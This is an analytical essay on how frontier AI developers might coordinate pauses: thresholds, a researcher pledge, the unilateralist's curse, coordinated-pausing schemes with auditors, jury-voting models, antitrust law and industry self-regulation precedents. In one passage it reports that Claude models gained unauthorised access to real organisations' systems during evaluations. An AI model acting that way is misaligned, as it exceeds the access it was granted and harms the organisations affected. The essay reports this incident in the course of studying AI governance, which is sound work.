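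The monitoring system is the most useful precedent for AI developers. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it is more than 90 percent complete and that Russia still operates the 32 stations and laboratories on its territory, although it revoked its ratification. On-site inspections must wait until the treaty is in force. Developers could similarly build the means to check one another while they wait for the last signature, but they might not get the most intrusive checks until the agreement started.

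A low threshold can fail in the opposite way. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 countries to take effect. It has been in force since 2021 and now has 75 ratifications. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, and that those states have been expanding their arsenals. Similarly, if an AI agreement could start with any five developers, it might start with five that were far behind the frontier.

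### A conditional pledge by researchers

Employees could use a threshold too. In 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge in which individual researchers would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open. It provisionally lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

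Researchers could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or doing only safety research at work. They would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, but would publish a running count for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A". Signers could then see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare. They could withdraw, and would have to if they changed employer.

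The idea came partly from a moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists agreed to halt a line of research they had pioneered, since they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers face greater personal risks. They could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. According to the proposal, there is also no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out.

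A pledge that requires N people at each of seven laboratories fails if any one laboratory falls short. The July 2026 petition on pacing gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to meet that condition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces an early count of 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9 percent). If N were 100, these three companies would have passed, but xAI, which was absent, would have blocked the pledge. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the petition didn't require anyone to stop work.

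A company's management could also carry on without the signers. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that laboratories still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect may be ending. If AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout by the same number of people will slow it less.

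### What should count toward the threshold

Headcount therefore measures how many people are willing to act, not how much AI development would stop. The same number of signers is also a larger share of a smaller company. Two hundred would be 3.6 percent of Anthropic's staff but only 1.9 percent of OpenAI's, and many employees at both companies don't do research. An agreement between companies doesn't have to count people the way a pledge by researchers does.

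Counting companies is simple and easy to verify, but it gives a developer far behind the leader the same weight as the leader. Weighting developers by computing power would solve that problem, much as the Montreal Protocol weighted countries by consumption and Kyoto weighted them by emissions. Suppose six developers have 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the agreement needs 55 percent. No single developer can block it at first. If the largest refuses, 70 percent remains, and the developers with 25 and 20 percent can each block it, as Russia could with Kyoto.

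The date on which shares are measured also matters. Both treaties used figures from a past year, so no country could change its weight during the negotiations. AI developers add computing power so quickly that last year's shares might be badly out of date, but using current shares would reward a company for buying chips before the vote. The parties would have to decide, too, whether to count chips that serve customers or only those used for research and training. A developer with a small share could still be dangerous, since some of Anthropic's most capable models needed relatively little computing power.

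Capability is more closely related to the danger, but capability scores can't meaningfully be added together. Two developers whose models each score 50 on an index aren't equivalent to one whose model scores 100, so "two thirds of the world's capability" has no clear meaning. The agreement could instead use capability scores to determine whose signature is essential, by requiring every developer within six months of the leader to join and recalculating the list regularly. Recalculation would be necessary because a fixed list can omit a leading developer. The pledge's fixed list of seven leaves out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model by October.

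Developers could combine these measures by requiring signatures from at least four companies that together have at least 70 percent of frontier computing power, without requiring any particular company to sign. In the example with six shares, the agreement could then start without the largest developer, but only if all five of the others joined, because together they have exactly 70 percent. If the largest developer also had the most capable model, the others might not want to start without it. Adding a capability condition would require its signature, which would give it a veto again.

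## The case for letting any one party call a halt

A participation threshold decides when an agreement begins. After that, a member may find that a model is dangerous, and there may be no time to organise a vote. Some proposals would therefore let a single developer or evaluator stop work for everybody. The main argument for this starts from the opposite situation, in which any one of several people can take a risky step alone.

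### The most optimistic judgement decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody in the group is selfish, and their estimates of the risk may be right on average. But any of them can publish, so the most optimistic scientist determines the outcome. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

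One of its real examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported some rabbits from England in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of n developers independently has probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, the probability that at least one developer releases such a model is 0.27 with three developers and 0.47 with six. If at least two of the six must agree to a release, the probability falls to 0.11.

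This suggests a high threshold for risky steps, such as releasing a model, and a low one for stopping them. These are often the same rule, because requiring unanimous approval for a release gives every developer a veto over it.

Shared blind spots would weaken this protection. If there is a 5 percent chance that a dangerous model fools all six developers at once, perhaps because they rely on the same tests, the risk of releasing it is at least 5 percent even if all six must approve. An additional veto helps most when the developer holding it looks for danger in a different way from the others.

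People who know about the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it without any agreement. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of a step averages zero, and both that value and the error in each person's estimate have a standard deviation of 1. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, each should wait for an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that agents who know they are fallible act more cautiously, so the curse isn't a general flaw of collective action. However, this correction depends on everyone caring only about the common good. A developer that expects to earn billions from a release has a reason to be less cautious than the model recommends.

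### The cost of stopping too often

By the same arithmetic, mistaken halts become more likely as more parties can call one. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem in reverse, where any one person can block a plan, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. If each of six developers independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous, and any one of them can block it, it will be blocked 47 percent of the time. With one major release a month, that is between five and six mistaken halts a year, or about 22 weeks if each lasts four weeks.

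Requiring two developers to agree before a halt would reduce mistaken halts, but dangerous models would get through more often. How much more often depends on how likely developers are to recognise danger. They know less about a rival's model than about their own, so the table gives each only a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Developers needed to call a halt, out of six | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
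| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 66% |

How many parties it should take to call a halt depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to halt a safe one. If one model in twenty is dangerous, lowering the requirement from two parties to one adds about 72 mistaken halts for each extra dangerous model stopped. Lowering it from three to two adds only about eight. Requiring one party is therefore best if missing a dangerous model is more than about 72 times as bad as halting a safe one, and requiring two is best if it is between about 8 and 72 times as bad.

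When the danger is a catastrophe, the ratio is probably far above 72, at least for a short halt. A six-month halt costs much more than a two-week one, so the ratio falls as halts get longer. Letting one party call a halt is therefore easier to justify when the halt is brief. Frequent false alarms may also do harm that the table leaves out, because people who have sat through several are less likely to believe the next.

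The error rates are the least certain numbers here, and 10 percent may be optimistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure that test results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems become more complex.

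Some critics think the curse is overrated. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissidents often brought about what people now see as progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably disagreed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But Ellsberg issued a warning and left others to act on it. An agreement could let anyone issue a warning and still require more than one person to support a halt.

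### From a failed test to a shared pause

The most detailed scheme of this kind does not rely on opinions at all. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that a failed safety test should start the halt. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or designing biological weapons.
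2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. A third party should probably oversee this work.
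5. Work restarts only when the developers reach a safety threshold. This might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

Somebody still has to define failure. Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They don't specify the level. Companies' own policies have also been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger the pause.

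The definition of a "similar" model matters almost as much. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power, but set no limits. A broad definition would stop a lot of harmless work, and a narrow one would let a rival carry on with a model that has the same dangerous ability. The scheme also doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them. Participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models, which some companies would refuse to do.

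Parts of this sequence happened in 2026 without any agreement. Axios reported that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. *Who Can Say No?* reports that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. So a notice from one developer can help its rivals know what to look for, even if they don't pause.

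The same episode shows how late a halt may come. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During those two months, nobody would have known there was a reason to call a halt.

### Who can start the pause

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart work.

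| Version | What starts a pause for everyone | Who enforces it | Who decides when work restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after a developer publishes a failure | Nobody | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A member's notice that its model failed an auditor's tests | The other members, through contractual penalties | The members together |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor's notice that any member's model failed | The auditor | The auditor |
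| Required pausing | A regulator's notice after a failed audit | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing gives no one the power to stop a rival. Under a pausing agreement, all members must stop when one member's model fails, but they depend on that member to tell them, and it has the most to lose from the news. It could also keep working and pay the contractual penalty, which would have to be very large to deter a company that expects to win the race.

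A mutual auditor gives notice itself, so a developer can't avoid a pause by staying silent. Alaga and Schuett consider this version the most promising until governments pass laws that require pausing. But they suspect that developers would hesitate to give one organisation so much power, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars and the auditor would sometimes have to rely on its own judgement. Felstead warns that this version may also function as a coordinated restraint on output.

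Developers might prefer to choose their own auditors and pause if any auditor fails a model. That could bring back the problem of many judges. If six auditors each tested the same model and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of a mistaken halt would again be 47 percent. If each developer hired only one auditor, it could pick the most lenient, and dangerous models would pass more often.

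Some evaluators already work with more than one frontier developer. METR helped document OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and then began investigating Anthropic's incidents (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let evaluators see material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is much of the access that a mutual auditor would need, but evaluators still lack the power to stop work. In October, *Who Can Say No?* concluded that outsiders at most laboratories could ask, warn or publish, but not stop anything.

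An auditor with that power would also need to be more independent than some evaluators are now. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, runs a joint business group with the company. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. An auditor that depended on one member for income might hesitate to fail that member's model, or be too willing to fail a rival's.

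### Voters who ignore their own evidence

A unanimity rule may be less safe than it looks when developers vote on releases instead of leaving the decision to an auditor. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) illustrates the problem with a model of juries. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that the others must have seen convincing evidence of guilt, and vote to convict as well.

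In one example, six developers must all approve a model's release, and each privately receives evidence that is right 90 percent of the time. Half of all models are dangerous, and the developers consider releasing a dangerous model as bad as blocking a safe one. One developer receives evidence of danger. That developer's vote matters only if the other five approve, and if they vote according to their evidence, their approval means that all five have evidence of safety. One of those five findings cancels out the developer's own, and each of the other four multiplies the odds of safety by nine. The odds are then 6,561 to 1 that the model is safe, so the developer approves it despite its own evidence.

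If every developer always did this, an approval would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. In the stable outcome, a developer with evidence of danger approves anyway 23 percent of the time in a group of three and 57 percent of the time in a group of six.

| Rule and voting behaviour | Dangerous model released, group of 3 | Dangerous model released, group of 6 | Safe model blocked, group of 3 | Safe model blocked, group of 6 |
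| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 27% | 47% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 2.9% | 5.5% | 21% | 23% |
| Majority (2 of 3, or 4 of 6) | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

When developers vote strategically under a unanimity rule, a group of six releases dangerous models more often than a group of three, and does worse on both kinds of error than it would under majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern for juries, where requiring unanimity may make both errors likely and the chance of convicting an innocent person may grow with jury size. Under the majority rules in the table, no developer can do better than by voting honestly.

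The effect is much weaker if developers fear one error more than the other. If they consider releasing a dangerous model 100 times worse than blocking a safe one, the strategic group of six releases a dangerous model only about 0.02 percent of the time. The objection therefore applies best to routine decisions, where a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are about equally bad.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

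Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when less is at stake. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit, whether honest or mistaken, prevents a conviction. Similarly, a rule that lets any one developer block a release might prevent most dangerous releases even if several members vote strategically, though it would still block some safe ones.

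Discussion before the vote could help more than changing the threshold. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen said that if jurors shared everything they knew, the voting rule wouldn't matter, because nobody would have private information left. But he doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people had thought. AI developers are unlikely to tell one another everything, but they could show their evidence to an auditor, which could tell all the members how many warnings it had received.

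A halt also differs from a verdict because it needn't be final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication and mistrials to the jury model. For each addition, it found conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. A brief halt resembles a mistrial, since it leads to more tests instead of settling the question. A developer with weak evidence of danger may be more willing to ask for two more weeks of testing than to reject a model permanently.

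### Halting a rival

Other industries let one person halt the work. Before a rocket launch, each station reports in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. *Who Can Say No?* offers both as examples for AI companies. They are better models for a stop inside one company than for a stop between rivals, because the people who can call a halt in these examples don't work for competing companies.

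Alaga and Schuett expect abuse both from developers that are behind and from those in the lead. A developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up, which would work best if the pause covered only the most capable models. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to protect its position. If the pause stops new training but leaves current products on sale, the leader keeps its customers and nobody can overtake it. A pause that covered all frontier training would give those behind less chance to catch up, but it would not discourage the leader from triggering one.

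The scheme has some protection against misuse, because a pause begins when a developer's own model fails. A company that wanted to stop its rivals would have to stop itself first and open the failed model to investigation. It would probably also need help from several teams, any of which might include a whistleblower. A rule that let developers accuse one another directly would lack this protection.

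Members could fine a company for calling a halt in bad faith, but the right fine is hard to set. If a false alarm would win a follower $50 million worth of customers, and an auditor can prove bad faith half the time, the fine must exceed $100 million to deter it. If the auditor also mistakes one honest false alarm in ten for a dishonest one, each honest false alarm carries an expected fine of more than $10 million. Some developers with real but uncertain evidence would then keep quiet.

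A neutral auditor and a time limit can reduce the damage without a fine. Any developer could start a halt at once, but it would lapse after three days unless the auditor found enough evidence to extend it. The five or six mistaken halts a year in the earlier example would last about 17 days in total instead of 22 weeks if the auditor rejected all of them. A follower would gain very little from a three-day halt. The members should settle these terms before they need them, much as stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops.

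A short limit on a halt may not give the auditor enough time to finish. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic its engineers had noticed in May, although nobody was treating it as an emergency. The auditor should be able to extend a halt when the evidence is serious but incomplete, perhaps with the agreement of two or three members.

### Starting again

Restarting work is risky, so the unilateralist's curse implies that it should require more developers to agree than stopping does. If each developer decides for itself, the most optimistic one restarts first and the others have a reason to follow. Requiring unanimity also works badly. Suppose a repair has succeeded, and each of six developers independently recognises this with probability 0.9. All six would agree to restart only 53 percent of the time, even if none had a selfish reason to refuse. At least four would agree 98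 percent of the time. If the repair had failed and each developer wrongly approved it with probability 0.1, at least four would approve it only about 0.1 percent of the time.

Requiring the auditor's clearance and four of six votes for a restart would prevent most mistaken restarts, and no single follower could keep the leader halted. However, the developers would probably all read the same auditor's report, so their votes would be a weaker check than independent votes would be.

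Alaga and Schuett point out that developers whose own models passed the tests will want to resume before the one whose model failed. Letting them do so would be fairer to them and would shorten the halt. But the company that reported the failure would fall behind its rivals, which gives the next company a reason to hide a failure. The members could reduce that incentive by making everyone wait for a fixed minimum period.

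Progress may also jump when the halt ends. Developers who can't train large models during a pause may keep improving their methods on smaller ones, then apply what they learned as soon as they regain full computing power. Alaga and Schuett warn that the pause must slow capabilities research, not just releases. An agreement could also have developers return to full speed in stages, with new tests before each increase in computing power.

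## The case against leaving the decision to the developers

All the arrangements described so far need the developers' consent at some point. Even an auditor that could halt everyone's work would get that power from contracts the companies chose to sign. Two groups of critics object to this. One wants laws that bind developers whether or not they agree. The other suspects that coordination protects the leading companies, and would rather rely on competition and each company's responsibility for its own products.

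### Binding law or open competition

The first group includes Amodei, the head of a leading developer. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release. By November he also wanted the law to halt development when a model passed certain danger thresholds, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

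Other supporters of binding law make a democratic argument. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private meetings. Austin cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 86 percent would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. These polls can't settle how strict a rule should be. But if the objection is right, even a unanimous agreement among developers would lack legitimacy, because most of the people exposed to the risk would have had no vote.

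Critics in the second group fear *regulatory capture*, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology adviser Eric Miller, compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for cheap generic copies. Like The American Conservative, Miller thinks only rich companies could easily comply. Mistral likewise said some incumbents were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

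David Sacks, the former Trump official, attacked the regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

A threshold like Amodei's would exempt small start-ups, but perhaps not a company like Mistral, which releases the weights of large models. Nobody can recall those weights, so a regulator would probably treat such models more strictly from the start. Evaluators could also be captured. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

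Capture is a danger for private agreements as well as for laws. The danger may even be greater for private agreements, since a public regulator usually has to publish its rules and defend them in court. People whose main fear is capture therefore have reason to oppose both agreements and laws, and many do.

Their alternative is to hold each company responsible for its own conduct. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, said existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would refuse to spend $10 billion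 on a safety measure that eliminated the risk. Competition doesn't correct this, because a rival that skips the measure can charge less.

### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Antitrust law already supports critics who prefer competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't consider the reasons for them. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

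The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead assessed the four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To one another, to stop when any member's model fails | High; a court might find it automatically illegal |
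| Mutual auditor | To the auditor, in separate contracts, to stop when it gives notice | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still cuts another's output |
| Required pausing | Nothing; they obey a law | None |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) identifies a central difficulty: the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. A firm commitment gives rivals a reason to stop, but it is also the contract that a plaintiff has to prove. Notices of failed tests tell the other developers when to stop, but leave a record of competitors discussing their products. Penalties deter cheating, but show that the companies meant to bind one another. Removing these features would make the pause easier to defend in court, but would leave each developer with little reason to believe that the others would keep to it.

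Safety may not be an acceptable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so a court can't easily accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry.

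AI developers would have some defences against an antitrust suit. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement automatically when they have little experience of it, or when an industry needs some joint restraints to have a product at all, as sports leagues do. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by an independent auditor using objective tests, because the harm it is meant to prevent is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the cost of testing these defences in court. Consumers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

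### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic wanted the government to remove some of this uncertainty. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and said it would help if the government mediated "or at least" enabled talks between the companies. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reported.

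The two companies may have been thinking of different activities. Sharing test methods is much safer legally than agreeing to limit the speed of development, and OpenAI was evidently less sure about such a limit. It had recently asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Wired reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*.

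Neither approach kept the companies out of court. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

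*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down alone.

The case has an obvious weakness, because courts have held that competitors don't break section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike, and the chief executives' replies contained no figure for how much anyone would slow. Lehane's confirmation that the three companies had been working together for several weeks helps the plaintiffs, although the work he confirmed concerned safety standards. The parties were still arguing about procedure in late October. SpaceXAI wanted to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration (Koenig,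 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

The possible damages are modest by the industry's standards. If 50 million subscribers each paid $20 a month and a slowdown cut the value of their subscriptions by a tenth for six months, they would lose $600 million, which a court would triple to $1.8 billion. The injunction the plaintiffs have asked for could matter more, because it could forbid the companies to coordinate just when they most wanted to.

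Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

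Several milder forms of protection exist or could exist, but they help least with limits on pace:

- A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cybersecurity threats. Developers might be able to use it for some AI incidents, but it does not cover release dates or speed limits.
- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend it to allow short, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.
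- The Justice Department can review a particular proposal in advance and state whether it would object. Along with the FTC, it could also replace the general guidelines on collaboration that the two agencies withdrew in December 2024. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit, though a judge might find the agencies' view persuasive.

The agreements that developers can most easily reach, on testing and incident reports, are also the safest legally. A joint pause is harder to agree on and harder to defend legally. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that a company considering a pause must manage legal risks beyond antitrust, including those arising from its directors' duties to shareholders.

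### What a law would change

A law that required developers to stop would solve both the holdout problem and the antitrust problem. Meta could not avoid it by refusing to sign, and developers that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring. They wouldn't need to promise one another anything, so the statute could include the commitment, notices and penalties that create antitrust risk in a private contract.

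If the government made the decision, it would need the consent of legislators and usually the president. A US bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can usually block it, and the president can then veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, and that Democrats could still meet resistance from the White House even though they will control both chambers from January 2027. Development continues by default while Congress and the White House disagree.

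These vetoes would protect a law once it passed. A company that disliked a speed limit would struggle to get it repealed, but Congress would also struggle to correct a badly chosen threshold, and Amodei notes that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act. A statute could let an agency adjust the thresholds, which would be faster but would give much of the power to whoever appoints the agency's head. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism for this reason.

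The executive can also obstruct a voluntary slowdown without new legislation. Austin describes how Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against frontier companies that tried to slow AI development. Later in September, the White House Accord endorsed regular meetings between its signatories, which Austin thinks looks like a soft antitrust waiver. The next morning, Ferguson revealed that the FTC was investigating several of the signatories. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so it doesn't target coordination itself. Still, an administration that can approve some coordination and threaten companies over other coordination has something close to a veto over what developers agree to.

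US states have fewer vetoes to overcome, and some have already acted. Tam's *United States* describes a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. These duties apply to companies that would never have volunteered for them, but none of them limits the pace of research. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but they have not become law. American law also cannot bind the research a Chinese developer does in China, so Sacks's point about China still holds.

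### Two industries that policed themselves

Developers may have to police themselves for some time if legislatures remain unable to act. Two American industries with far more members than there are frontier AI developers tried this, each after a disaster, but they chose very different sanctions.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and inspect them. Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the late 1980s the main US trade association for chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a programme with codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect in *Industry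 Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant, several dozen in all | Well over 100 chemical companies; many others stayed out |
| Checks | Regular inspections by INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly the companies' own reports |
| Sanctions | Grades shown to fellow chief executives; effects on insurance | Expulsion in theory, but not in practice |
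| Outside backing | A federal regulator that could close a plant | Ordinary environmental law, but no regulator enforcing the codes |
| Measured result | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | No faster reduction in pollution than at non-members |

INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public. According to Rees, INPO's president presented them at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a poorly run plant had to face the other executives. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums.

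Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC's power in the background. Utilities knew that if they ignored their peers, the regulator might step in.

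Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there were also no American non-members for comparison.

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, using government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants owned by 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies when they joined. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggest that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let a company benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

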